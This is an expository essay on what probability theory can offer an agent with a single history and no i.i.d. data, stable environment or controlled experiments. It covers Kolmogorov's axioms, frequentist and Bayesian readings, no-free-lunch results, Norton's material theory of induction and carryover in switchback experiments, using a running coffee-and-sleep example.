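# Probability for agents without controlled experiments, i.i.d. data or a stable environment

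## What probability theory assumes about the world it is applied to

Probability theory is the mathematics of chance and uncertain belief. Insurers, physicists and medical statisticians apply it mostly to situations that recur, such as claims on a policy, radioactive decays or patients in a trial, and many of its most useful results depend on that recurrence. A person, animal or machine acting in the open world often can't rely on it. It may meet a situation only once, its earlier choices may have changed what it meets next, and its surroundings may be changing too slowly for it to detect from its own records. Philosophers of statistics have long studied how much probability theory can offer such an agent, and mathematicians working on the theory of agents took up the question fairly recently.

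An *agent* here is anything that alternates between choosing actions and receiving observations. One example is a woman who suspects that afternoon coffee spoils her sleep. Each afternoon she either drinks a cup or doesn't (the action), and each morning she records whether she slept well or badly (the observation). Her *environment* is whatever determines the next observation, including street noise, the season, her body, and possibly all her earlier cups and nights, since bodies get used to caffeine. If aₜ is the action on day t and oₜ is the observation that follows, her *history* after t days is the sequence a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ. She has exactly one such history. A *general environment* is one for which we assume no repetition, independence or stability.

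### The axioms

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave the rules of probability their modern form in 1933, in a short book known by the first word of its German title, the *Grundbegriffe*. Most of the rules were much older. As Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, recount, Jacob Bernoulli and Abraham de Moivre had defined a probability in the early eighteenth century as a ratio: the number of equally likely cases that favour an event, divided by the number of all cases. On that definition the addition rule is a theorem, which anyone can prove by counting. Kolmogorov dropped the equally likely cases and made addition an axiom. Let Ω be the set of all possible outcomes, and let an event be a set of outcomes. Then:

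- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A;
- P(Ω) = 1, so that the certain event has probability 1;
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both happen.

A further axiom, continuity, extends the addition rule to infinite sequences of exclusive events. The conditional probability of A given B is defined as P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero. Suppose the coffee drinker puts probability 0.3 on a bad night on Monday and 0.12 on bad nights on both Monday and Tuesday. Her probability for a bad night on Tuesday, given a bad night on Monday, is then 0.12/0.3 = 0.4.

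Two events are *independent* when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). She gave each night a 0.3 probability of being bad, so independence would have required her to give two bad nights in a row a probability of 0.09. The axioms don't require independence, so they also allow 0.12. Philosophers call any set of probabilities that obeys the axioms *coherent*.

### Three things the axioms leave out

Most of the theorems that people use in practice add something to the axioms, usually one of three conditions.

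Observations are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) when they all come from the same distribution p and, once p is known, knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. In symbols, P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ). The coffee drinker may lack i.i.d. data because each cup slightly changes their body before the next one.

A process is *stationary* when its probabilities do not depend on the date, so that any pattern of successive observations is as probable starting next year as starting today. Rain that comes in spells can be stationary even though successive days are not independent. The process her diary records may not be stationary, because she is getting older, and a two-year diary would barely show a change that takes thirty years.

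In a *controlled experiment*, the experimenter varies one factor and either holds everything else that matters fixed or balances it by randomization, which means using a chance device to decide which trial gets which treatment. An agent may be unable to run one. For example, someone who wants to know whether afternoon coffee affects her sleep can't compare a Tuesday with coffee to the same Tuesday without it. She could toss a coin each afternoon to decide whether to drink coffee, but this would help only to the extent that one day's coffee doesn't affect her sleep on later nights.

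### How Kolmogorov tied the axioms to experience

Nothing so far connects the function P to what happens in the world. Kolmogorov made the connection in two pages of the *Grundbegriffe*, which *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Vovk, 2026) examines closely. He starts with a complex of conditions, S, that can be repeated an unlimited number of times, such as throwing a particular die from a particular cup onto a particular table. Each event A that may or may not occur under S has a number P(A), and two principles give this number its practical meaning.

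Under Principle A, if S is repeated a large number of times, n, and the event A happens m times, the frequency m/n will, with practical certainty, be close to P(A). Under Principle B, if P(A) is very small, one can be practically certain that A will not happen the next time S occurs. Vovk points out that both principles require someone to name A beforehand. Any exact sequence of a hundred coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, yet one such sequence occurs every time someone tosses a coin a hundred times.

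The second principle, usually called Cournot's principle, is older. It is named after Antoine-Augustin Cournot, who held in 1843 that probability theory connects to the physical world only by treating events of vanishingly small probability as impossible. The threshold was a matter of taste. The French mathematician Émile Borel, whom Shafer and Vovk discuss, treated a probability of one in a million as negligible on the human scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ as negligible on the cosmic scale.

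Kolmogorov also used repetition to justify the axioms. Suppose that in 200 throws of a die, a five comes up 30 times and a six 36 times. "Five or six" has then come up 66 times, and 66/200 = 30/200 + 36/200. Frequencies of mutually exclusive events add up, so he thought it appropriate that the probabilities they approximate should add up too. An agent without repeatable conditions therefore loses this reason for obeying the axioms, as well as a way of measuring probabilities.

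Requiring S to be repeatable also requires the "everything else held fixed or balanced" of a controlled experiment. A second throw of a die repeats the first only if everything that affects the result is the same again, or varies from throw to throw without any pattern that would bias the count. Somebody arranges this by putting the die back in the cup and shaking it. An agent who wants to compare two actions must also vary one factor. To get one probability of a bad night with coffee and another without it, the coffee drinker needs two complexes of conditions, each repeatable without limit, that are alike except for the coffee, like the two arms of a controlled experiment. Conditions sometimes repeat without anyone resetting them (one atom of radium is as good as another), but the conditions of a person's nights do not.

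Mathematicians of the period knew that exact sameness was an idealization. Guido Castelnuovo's textbook of 1919 spoke of trials "under identical conditions", while Jacques Hadamard wrote in 1922 that nobody can verify that two cases are perfectly equivalent. He gave the example of throwing sand out of a cup, where one grain may well be more likely than another to land first. He thought this did little harm, since the chance that any particular grain lands first is negligible either way. This defence works for events that are improbable under every reasonable description of the cup, but it is less useful for deciding whether a probability is 0.3 or 0.4.

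### What the single trial can and cannot carry

Many of Kolmogorov's predecessors thought Principle A superfluous, because they could derive it from Principle B. The derivation treats n trials as one large experiment and assumes that the trials are independent, each with the same probability p of the event. The variance of the frequency m/n, a measure of its spread, is then p(1 − p)/n, because variances of independent trials add. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that m/n misses p by more than ε is at most p(1 − p)/(nε²), which is never more than 1/(4nε²). This probability is very small for large n, so by Principle B, m/n will not miss p by more than ε.

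With ε = 0.05, the bound is 100/n. After 100 nights it is 1, which is uninformative. It falls to 0.1 after 1,000 nights and to 0.01 after 10,000, or about 27 years. Sharper inequalities give much smaller bounds, but they also need independence or some substitute for it. If every night had the same outcome as the first, the spread would not shrink however many nights she recorded.

It is unclear why Kolmogorov kept both principles. One explanation Vovk considers is that the separate trials need not be i.i.d., in which case the derivation fails and Principle A has to be assumed separately. He finds it more convincing that Kolmogorov wanted a way to measure probabilities, at least in principle, which Principle A provides.

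The derivation also matters for an agent with a single history, because it treats 10,000 nights as one trial of a larger experiment. Principle B then applies to that one trial, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the 10,000 nights. Shafer and Vovk distinguish this strong form of Cournot's principle, which concerns an event singled out before a single trial, from a weak form, under which improbable events happen rarely over many trials. The weak form is of little use to an agent that gets one trial. The strong form still applies, but only if the agent has a probability for whole histories, which it cannot get from frequencies because it has only one history to count. Kolmogorov later cautioned that inferring what has happened in a particular case from what usually happens is reasonable only with some reason to think that the case has "no special features".

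Even if each of many single-trial predictions is practically certain, an agent cannot safely assume that all of them will be true. Kolmogorov remarked that two practically certain statements are also practically certain jointly, though slightly less so, but that nothing follows about the conjunction of a very large number of them. For example, an accident with a probability of one in 10,000 on any given day is negligible today. Over 10,000 days, the daily probabilities sum to 1, so the axioms allow the accident to be certain to happen on one of those days.

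Vovk proves that the axioms Kolmogorov justified by frequencies allow a probability assignment in which an event has probability zero on each day, independently of the other days, yet happens on some day with probability 1. For any fixed number of days, this assignment gives the same forecasts as one in which the event never happens. The continuity axiom rules such assignments out, but Kolmogorov conceded that its empirical meaning was "almost impossible to elucidate". The axioms that frequencies support therefore do not determine the probability that the event ever happens, even when the probabilities for every finite number of days are fixed.

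### Frequency and belief

Kolmogorov's two pages belong to one of the two main readings of probability, which Mayo and Cox (2006) describe in *Frequentist statistics*. On one reading, a probability is a degree of confidence in a proposition, which varies with the evidence; on the other, it gets its meaning from the relative frequency of a kind of event in a series of repetitions. Significance tests use the second reading. An error probability of 5 per cent means that the test would reject a true hypothesis in 5 per cent of cases in a hypothetical long run of repeated sampling.

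The frequency reading needs a class of repeatable trials in which the relative frequency converges. *Nine Counter-Arguments To Frequentism* quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek's definition of the hypothetical version, in which the probability of an attribute is p if its relative frequency would converge to p in an infinite sequence of cases. The agent does not have to observe infinitely many trials, but still needs evidence of what would happen in such a sequence. *Unsolicited Discussion on Statistics, Epistemology, and Objective Bayesianism* reproduces a passage in which Leonard Savage, who did not hold the frequency view himself, says that its adherents can get this evidence only from observed repetitions. The repetitions must agree reasonably closely with the mathematical idea of independent events "all with the same probability". This is easy to check for a penny, but the coffee drinker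 cannot even say whether the class should include all nights, only those with coffee, or only those with coffee since she changed jobs.

None of this is an obstacle if probabilities are read as degrees of belief. Someone may assign a probability of 0.2 to a war next year without imagining a series of next years. *Against Conditionalization* (Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos, 1989) summarizes Bayesian epistemology as requiring an agent's degrees of belief to obey the probability axioms. A usual argument for this requirement is that an agent who violates the axioms would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. When the agent learns new evidence E, it replaces P(H) with P(H | E). Formally, the data need not be i.i.d., because the agent can hold a joint distribution over entire histories, with any dependence among the data.

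The belief reading makes sense whatever the world is like, but whether the beliefs are any good depends on the world. Two people with the same record of fifty nights can assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a bad night tomorrow and both be coherent, because they started from different opinions about how the future resembles the past. Finding out which of them has the better method means seeing how both methods perform over many sets of data, so the test needs repetition even though the definition of probability as belief does not. *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026) calls frequentist evaluation the only way to compare methods, including Bayesian ones. Such an evaluation requires a reasonable distribution of data to average over and a range of plausible parameter values. Cross-validation, in which the statistician hides part of the data and predicts it from the rest,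 can compare methods without an explicit model, but only if the hidden part resembles the cases that the agent will face later.

### An exchange about identical experiments

The same difficulty came up between two theorists of agency, Jessica Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy discussed her theory of *infra-Bayesianism*, which uses sets of probability distributions in place of single ones. Taylor commented that the theory seemed broadly compatible with frequentism. She started from Karl Popper's view that a scientific law must be open to refutation by observation, and suggested that extending this requirement from deterministic laws to probabilistic ones leads to the frequentist significance test.

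Kosoy agreed, and thought her theory arguably solves a problem with frequentism. Frequentists define a probability as the limit of a frequency, but the frequency may have no limit. In the real world, she wrote, convergence would take an infinite sequence of "truly identical experiments", and nobody ever has more than a long sequence of similar ones. Her theory uses a set of probabilities, which contains every value that the frequency keeps coming arbitrarily close to and all the mixtures of those values. She described the theory as more a synthesis than a branch of frequentism, since it also keeps Bayesian priors, the probabilities that an agent assigns to hypotheses before seeing the data.

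Kosoy says that infinitely many trials and identical trials are both missing. The lack of infinitely many trials is less serious, because Chebyshev's bound gives a usable answer after finitely many. The lack of identical trials is harder to work around, because the bound assumes them. Throws of dice and tosses of pennies are similar enough that treating them as identical has caused few problems in centuries of practice. There is no such record for environments in general. An agent can still treat several situations as alike and learn by comparing them, but their likeness is then a further assumption, which neither the axioms nor a single history can verify.

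## Ten coin tosses: what the axioms alone allow

Suppose a person is about to toss a coin ten times, and each toss lands heads with probability 1/2. If we assume nothing else, the tosses may be independent, or any toss may affect later ones, and the axioms allow the probability of ten heads to be anything from 0 to 0.5. Someone who has taken a course in probability will probably multiply ten halves together and get 1/1,024, or about 0.001, but that calculation relies on the tosses being independent.

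The upper limit follows from the addition rule. Whenever all ten tosses land heads, the first one does, so ten heads can't be more probable than heads on the first toss, which has probability 1/2. The probability of ten heads reaches 1/2 if the person tosses the coin once and reads the result out ten times. It is 0 if the person tosses once and then alternates, reading out "heads, tails, heads" or "tails, heads, tails" and so on. In both cases, each of the ten results is heads with probability 1/2, as assumed. Someone who repeats the first result with probability w, and alternates otherwise, gets ten heads with probability w/2, which can be any number between the limits.

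Many real records resemble one toss read out ten times. If roadworks start outside the coffee drinker's window, ten bad nights in a row are more like one toss than ten.

### Ninety heads in a hundred

More tosses do not help by themselves. Suppose 100 tosses each land heads with probability 1/2, again without assuming independence, and let q be the probability of at least 90 heads. The expected number of heads is 50 whether or not the tosses are independent, because expectations always add. The cases with 90 or more heads contribute at least 90q to that expectation, and the other cases contribute at least zero. So 90q ≤ 50, which means q is at most 5/9, or about 0.56. This is an instance of Markov's inequality, by which P(X ≥ a) ≤ m/a for any a > 0 if the quantity X is never negative and has mean m.

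No argument could lower the bound, because some coherent distributions reach it. Suppose that with probability 5/9 someone picks 90 of the 100 places at random, writes "heads" in those and "tails" in the other 10. With probability 4/9 they write "tails" in all 100. Each place then has heads with probability 5/9 × 9/10 = 1/2. These tosses are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same results is equally probable, so assuming exchangeability doesn't lower the bound either.

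Independence changes the answer enormously. Hoeffding's inequality says that in n independent tosses of a fair coin, the probability of at least n/2 + t heads is at most exp(−2t²/n). With n = 100 and t = 40 this is exp(−32), or about 10⁻¹⁴. (The exact figure is smaller still, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.)

Let X be the number of heads and λ a positive number. The proof applies Markov's inequality to exp(λ(X − 50)), which grows with the number of heads. If the tosses are independent, the mean of this quantity is a product of 100 factors, one for each toss. Each factor equals (e^(λ/2) + e^(−λ/2))/2, which is at most exp(λ²/8). The probability of at least 90 heads is therefore at most exp(100λ²/8 − 40λ), which is exp(−32) when λ = 1.6. Only the step from a mean to a product of means uses independence, and it accounts for the whole difference between the bounds 0.56 and 10⁻¹⁴.

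Assumptions weaker than independence give intermediate bounds. If no two tosses are correlated, for example, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 1/64, or about 0.016. The gap between the bounds with and without assuming independence widens as the record gets longer. For at least 90 per cent heads in 1,000 tosses, Hoeffding's bound is about 10⁻¹³⁹, while Markov's is still 5/9. By Cournot's principle, an agent who assumes independence can therefore treat such a record as practically impossible, but one who assumes only the probability of heads on each toss cannot rule out that it is more likely than not.

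### Any rule for the next toss

An agent usually wants to know what happens next, given what has happened so far. A *prediction rule* assigns a probability of heads on the next toss to every possible history of tosses. For example, a contrarian rule might give heads a probability of 0.1 if most tosses so far were heads, 0.9 if most were tails, and 0.5 if the two are level. After ten heads in a row, someone who follows this rule is 90 per cent confident that the next toss will be tails.

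This looks like a mistake that the axioms should catch, but they do not. To see why, write r(x | h) for the probability that a rule gives to the outcome x after the history h, and define the probability of a whole sequence by multiplying the rule's successive predictions:

P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = r(x₁) × r(x₂ | x₁) × … × r(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁).

None of these numbers is negative. For any history h, the probabilities of "h then heads" and "h then tails" add up to P(h), because the rule's probabilities for heads and tails add up to 1. The total over all sequences of a given length is therefore 1. A standard theorem of Carathéodory, which *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) applies to this case, extends P to exactly one distribution over infinite sequences that satisfies Kolmogorov's axioms. To compute the conditional probability of the next toss from P, we divide one product by a shorter one, which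 gives r back.

A distribution P determines a prediction rule with one exception, which Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction*. If an outcome occurs that the rule gave probability zero, calculating the next prediction from P would mean dividing by zero, so P no longer determines what to predict. The axioms allow any prediction in that case too.

The contrarian rule is consistent with the original assumption of a probability of 1/2 for each toss. The rule treats heads and tails alike, so before the first toss, every toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads. The same is true of all the distributions below.

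| How the tosses depend on one another | Ten heads in a row | Heads on toss eleven, after ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| All repeat the first toss | 0.5 | 1 |
| Follow the past majority with probability 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| Go against the past majority with probability 0.9 | 0.0000000005 | 0.1 |
| Alternate | 0 | undefined |

### Proofs that a model exists

The physicist Richard Cox proved that anyone who assigns numerical probabilities to statements and revises them reasonably, by his definition, must obey the probability axioms. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved something similar about people who accept bets. Some researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology have concluded from these theorems that only probabilistic models of reasoning are rational. The computer scientist Davis (2013), in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability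 Theory*, accepts the theorems but thinks they offer very little support for that conclusion. They show that some probabilistic model fits a rational reasoner's beliefs, but not that any useful model does.

One of his reasons is that the axioms place few constraints on how evidence affects probabilities. Suppose six pieces of evidence might bear on a conclusion. They form 64 combinations, counting the case of no evidence, and the axioms allow the conclusion to have any probability strictly between 0 and 1 given each combination. The coffee drinker may give a bad night a probability of 0.9 after coffee, 0.1 after coffee and street noise, and 0.9 after coffee, noise and a late supper. She can make these numbers consistent by treating each larger combination as sufficiently rare.

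Another reason is that a model has to specify so many numbers. A general distribution over k yes-or-no propositions has 2ᵏ − 1 free numbers. For ten tosses that is 1,023, and assuming that each toss is fair removes only ten of them. For 100 tosses it is about 10³⁰. According to Davis, a useful model has a small multiple of k numbers, or k² at most, and modellers usually reduce the count this far by assuming that many things are independent. The theorems give no reason to expect those assumptions to hold.

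His best example compares two experiments. In one, an experimenter shows photographs of Roman Catholic priests to people who don't know that all priests are male. A sensible subject might begin with a probability of 0.1 that all 400,000 priests are male, 0.1 that none are, and the remaining 0.8 spread evenly over the proportions in between. After eleven photographs of men, the probability that all are male is 0.6. In the other experiment, the photographs are of babies born in Brazil last year, and all eleven show boys. A sensible subject would treat each baby's sex as independent of the others, like tosses of a fair coin. Seeing eleven boys then doesn't change the probabilities for the babies not yet seen, and it remains extremely improbable that all the babies were boys.

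Both models are coherent, and would remain so if someone swapped them. Davis thinks anyone who swapped them would be far more irrational than people who commit the conjunction fallacy by judging "A and B" more probable than A, yet only the fallacy violates the axioms. He also imagines a subject whose confidence that all priests are male goes from 0.1 to 0.9 after one photograph and returns to 0.1 after three. Even these answers are coherent if the subject has suitable beliefs about how many photographs the experimenter meant to show, though Davis remarks that the resulting model adds no explanation to the raw answers.

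Davis regards the practical usefulness of probabilistic models as beyond dispute, and these examples don't count against it. They show that the usefulness comes from knowledge that isn't in the axioms, in this case that priests belong to an institution with rules about its members' sex and that no such rules apply to births.

### Counting every sequence equally

Coherence doesn't favour one rule over another, and neither does performance if every sequence counts equally. This is the simplest *no-free-lunch theorem*. Suppose a rule predicts heads or tails on each toss, rather than giving a probability. Among the sequences that begin with a given history, half continue with heads and half with tails, so the rule's next prediction is right in exactly half of them. Its average score over all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses is therefore five out of ten, whatever the rule is. The spread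 of scores is also the same, because every rule gets all ten tosses right on one sequence, all ten wrong on another, and exactly five right on 252 of them.

The result depends on how we score forecasts, and Sterkenburg points out that a precise no-free-lunch theorem has to specify what counts as success. Suppose forecasters state a probability for each toss and receive a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability they gave to what happened. A constant forecast of 1/2 then has the best average over all sequences, but it ignores earlier tosses, so it is no use to someone who wants to learn from them.

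*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a more intuitive version. An unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them map 0 to any particular value. For example, the function that gives the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 fits the observations and maps 0 to 9. Someone who initially gave every function the same probability would still give each possible value at 0 a probability of 1/19 after seeing the data.

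A defender of ordinary learning will object to the equal weights, because giving every sequence of ten tosses a weight of 1/1,024 is the same as believing that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, which leaves nothing to learn. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) acknowledges that the average in the theorem amounts to a uniform prior. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the theorems make random data as likely as structured data, although people constantly make general assumptions about the world that usually work.

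They have usually worked in the past, but the theorem applies to that record too. A record of earlier learning problems is a longer sequence, and if every continuation counts equally, success on the earlier problems does not favour any answer to the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in a very large population computes some fixed function, and on each day only the creatures that give the right answer to that day's problem survive. If the first generation contains every function in equal numbers, then after three days of selection the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection improves later performance only if some functions were more common than others in the first generation. The theorem doesn't determine which sequences to favour, and Ebtekar and colleagues defend a prior over all computer programs that favours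 short ones.

### The comparison with logic

Many Bayesians can accept everything so far because they never expected to get predictions from the axioms alone. de Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, traces their view to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s called the laws of probability "laws of consistency, an extension to partial beliefs of formal logic". Colin Howson made the comparison with logic central to his defence of Bayesian reasoning. People can use deductive logic to check which beliefs are inconsistent and what follows from their premises, but they can't use it alone to work out whether it will rain, because they have to find the premises elsewhere. In Howson's version, the prior is the premise and the probabilities after the evidence are the conclusion. Allowing a silly prior is then no more a fault in the axioms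 than allowing a valid argument from silly premises is a fault in logic.

A prior can supply what the axioms lack, and it determines exactly what an agent must conclude from the tosses. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to "the tosses are fair and independent" and 1/2 to "every toss repeats the first". Ten heads have probability 1/1,024 on the first hypothesis and 1/2 on the second, so after ten heads the odds are 512 to 1 in favour of repetition, and the probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.999. If the agent had given repetition a probability of only one in a million, ten heads would raise it to about 0.0005 and thirty heads would raise it above 0.99.

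The consistency test also exposes real mistakes. The lecture notes *Probabilism* give the example of someone who assigns 0.4 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.5 to "A or B", where A and B can't both happen. Suppose this person treats those numbers as fair prices for bets that pay £1. A bookmaker can sell them the bets on A and on B for a total of £0.60 and buy a bet on "A or B" from them for £0.50. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the person loses £0.10. No such set of bets exists against someone whose probabilities obey the axioms, and that includes the contrarian. The contrarian would still lose heavily on a coin that kept landing heads, but might do very well on one that alternated.

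Some restrictions are tighter than the one on ten heads. The coffee drinker gives 0.3 to a bad night on Monday, 0.3 to one on Tuesday and 0.12 to both, so her probability for a bad Tuesday after a good Monday must be (0.3 − 0.12)/0.7, or about 0.26. She can't expect to become more pessimistic about Tuesday after a good Monday as well as after a bad one.

The axioms can yield useful conclusions because, given some of an agent's probabilities, they restrict the others, sometimes to a single number. But they don't supply the initial probabilities. If the agent has settled nothing about how the tosses depend on one another, no record of past tosses, however long, rules out any probability for the next one.

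Howson also claimed that the comparison with logic solves the problem of induction, and de Canson disagrees. Howson's solution was the usual Bayesian rule for learning from evidence, which he thought could be justified even if the prior couldn't. De Canson replies that the rule tells agents to keep as much of their old opinions as the evidence allows, and if those opinions are mere prejudices, it is hard to see why anyone should keep them. Ramsey had made the related point that the resulting beliefs are justified only if the initial ones were. This seems right to me for logic too, since a person who dislikes the conclusion of a valid argument can always give up a premise.

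### Norton's objection: only local facts license an induction

The philosopher of science John Norton rejects the idea that one logic of induction, Bayesian or otherwise, could work everywhere. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) argued that "all inductive inference is local", meaning that facts about a subject, rather than a universal rule, license inferences about it. Marie Curie could generalize about the crystals of radium chloride from her own samples because of facts about how such substances crystallize, but the same form of inference would fail for the sex of Brazilian babies.

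His later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, generalises the argument. A logic of induction has to rule out some logical possibilities, or it would never favour one continuation over another. What it rules out could still happen, so the logic suits some domains and misleads in others. It would be universal only if a single fact held in every domain and justified it. Philosophers who looked for such a fact, which they called the uniformity of nature, found only principles that were false or too hedged to mean anything.

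Norton accepts Bayesian calculations when a physical theory supplies the chances, but objects to them when nothing in the world supports the probabilities used. One example is the "doomsday argument", in which the only evidence is that the world has lasted t years. If we assume, as the argument requires, that t is equally likely to be any year of the world's total span, this evidence favours an end now over an end at 10t years by a factor of ten. Norton thinks the evidence is too thin to support so strong a conclusion, which he attributes to the assumed probabilities.

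A Bayesian of the kind Sterkenburg describes can agree with much of this. On this view, a prior expresses inductive assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and no prior is universal. Norton's local facts enter the calculation through the prior. The person who uses one model for priests and another for babies is responding to the facts Norton has in mind, and uses the same axioms to work out the consequences in both cases.

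This answer doesn't settle whether the axioms are universal, which Norton denies. The betting argument assumes that for every proposition an agent has a price at which it would take either side of a bet. That is reasonable in a casino or an insurance office, but elsewhere an agent may sensibly refuse to bet. *Probabilism* concedes that real people don't value bets in the required way, and instead imagines a counterpart with the same beliefs who wants only money. If the counterpart's beliefs are irrational, so are the original person's. This deals with people who dislike gambling, but it still assumes that the person's beliefs are single numbers, which Norton disputes.

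His own theory has a difficulty that matters more to an agent with one history. A fact can justify an inference even if nobody knows it, but an agent can act only on facts that it knows or believes. Thomas Kelly argued in 2010 that if the agent needs prior knowledge of the facts, the theory faces a regress much like the original problem of induction, since the agent presumably learned those facts by earlier inductions. An agent in a general environment can use a local fact only as something it already believes about that environment, and a Bayesian would call that belief part of the prior.

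## Switching between two actions in one world: experiments with lasting effects

An agent can try to learn facts about its environment by experiment. But the coffee drinker can't have the same Tuesday both with and without coffee. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

His model, which he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin, starts with *units*, which are the patients, pupils or plots of land that may receive a treatment. Each unit has two potential outcomes, one if it gets the treatment and one if it doesn't, and the effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between them. Only one of the two happens, so nobody can observe the difference. This is easy to overlook in familiar cases. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on feels sure that it would otherwise have stayed off, and that confidence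 comes from assumptions about the room. Holland remarks that they would be less sure if the light had been going on and off by itself beforehand.

Holland describes three ways around the problem. A laboratory scientist can treat one of two units and leave the other alone, assuming the two are identical. Careful preparation makes that assumption plausible but can't prove it. Someone with a single unit can try both conditions in turn, assuming that the response doesn't depend on the date (*temporal stability*) and that the first trial doesn't change the unit enough to affect the second (*causal transience*). Someone with a large population can randomize the treatment and compare the two groups' averages to estimate the average effect over the population. Holland warns that if the effect varies a lot between units, this average may be irrelevant to the particular unit of interest.

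The coffee drinker has no identical twin living an identical life to compare herself with. Stability and transience are assumptions about her environment, and neither is guaranteed in a general environment. She could toss a coin every afternoon to decide whether to drink coffee and then compare the nights, but that treats each night as a separate unit, unaffected by earlier cups. If Monday's cup still affects Tuesday night, there is *carryover*, which *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) describes as interference between units in time. How much transience she has to assume depends on what she wants to know.

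### Coffee today and coffee yesterday

Suppose she records how many minutes she takes to fall asleep, and that the true rule, which she doesn't know, is

minutes = 10 + 2 × (coffee today) + 3 × (coffee yesterday),

where each bracket is 1 if she drank coffee that day and 0 if she didn't. She takes 10 minutes if she never drinks coffee and 15 if she drinks it every day. She is deciding whether to keep the habit, so the number she needs is 5.

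If she tosses a coin every day, half of her coffee days and half of her other days follow a coffee day. The previous day's coffee then adds 1.5 minutes to both averages, which come to 13.5 and 11.5, so her estimate is 2 minutes. This is correct for how much one cup delays sleep on the same night, but she was asking a different question. A longer experiment would only make her more confident in the same estimate.

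She can do better by tossing the coin once per block of L days. In a coffee block, every day except the first follows a coffee day, and the first does so half the time. Carryover therefore adds an average of 3(L − ½)/L minutes in coffee blocks and 3(½)/L in the other blocks. The difference is 3 − 3/L, so with the 2 minutes from the same day's cup, her estimate averages 5 − 3/L. If she also ignores the first night of each block, every remaining night follows a day with the same action, and her estimate averages exactly 5.

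The table adds a sleeping pill that shortens the wait by 2 minutes on the night she takes it and lengthens it by 3 minutes the next night.

| Design | Estimated effect of coffee (minutes) | Estimated effect of the pill (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss every day | 2 | −2 |
| Strict alternation, day on and day off | −1 | −5 |
| Coin toss every 2 days | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Coin toss every 10 days | 4.7 | 0.7 |
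| Coin toss every 10 days, first night ignored | 5 | 1 |
| True effect of every day rather than never | 5 | 1 |

When a daily coin toss decides whether she takes the pill, it seems to help her fall asleep, but taking it every night makes her fall asleep more slowly. Strict alternation gives the wrong sign for both, because she always did the opposite the day before.

Ignoring one night per block works here because the carryover lasts one day. Suppose instead that the extra 3 minutes come from the coffee she drank 30 days ago. Blocks of any length up to 30 days then give an estimate of 2, and blocks of 60 days give 3.5. If she gradually lengthened her blocks and stopped when the estimate settled, she would stop too early. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* proposes using earlier experiments to choose the design, which is useful to a firm that has run many similar experiments. It also warns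 of larger errors when the effect doesn't grow steadily as treatment continues.

No experimental design helps if the delay is longer than her whole record. If she had never drunk coffee before a year-long experiment, and the extra 3 minutes arrive after 400 days, her diary will be the same as if coffee added 2 minutes and had no later effect. She can't tell from it whether the long-run effect is 2 minutes or 5, so she needs a limit on the delay from another source.

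### What a bound on carryover buys

Some firms are in her position. A ride-hailing company can't test a new pricing rule by giving it to half the drivers in a city, because their behaviour would affect the other half. It can treat the city as one unit and switch it between the old rule and the new one, which the industry calls a *switchback experiment*. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) shows how to do this if the company knows a number m such that actions more than m periods old no longer affect the outcome.

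They assume little else. They treat the potential outcomes as fixed, unknown numbers within some finite range, and don't assume that these are i.i.d. or stationary, or that they follow any particular model. All the probability in the analysis comes from the experimenter's coin tosses. The estimator uses a period's outcome only if the experimenter took the same action in that period and in each of the m periods before it. It divides that outcome by the probability of such a run, adds up the results for treatment and subtracts those for control. Averaged over all possible coin tosses, the estimate equals the effect of always acting rather than never acting during the experiment.

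A single run of the experiment may still give a very bad answer. Suppose the coffee drinker knows that m = 1 and tosses a coin on each of four days. If the coin comes up coffee every day, the formula gives an estimate of 60 minutes. If it never does, the estimate is −40, and if the days alternate, it is 0. The average over all sixteen sequences is 5, as it should be, but none of these three estimates is a good basis for a decision.

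Tossing the coin more often gives more independent trials but leaves fewer usable periods. With a toss every period, only one period in 2ᵐ is usable, which for m = 10 is about one in a thousand. Bojinov and colleagues found that tossing a fair coin every m periods, but making the first and last blocks 2m periods long, does best against the worst possible outcomes. With twelve periods and m = 2, the experimenter tosses before periods 1, 5, 7 and 9.

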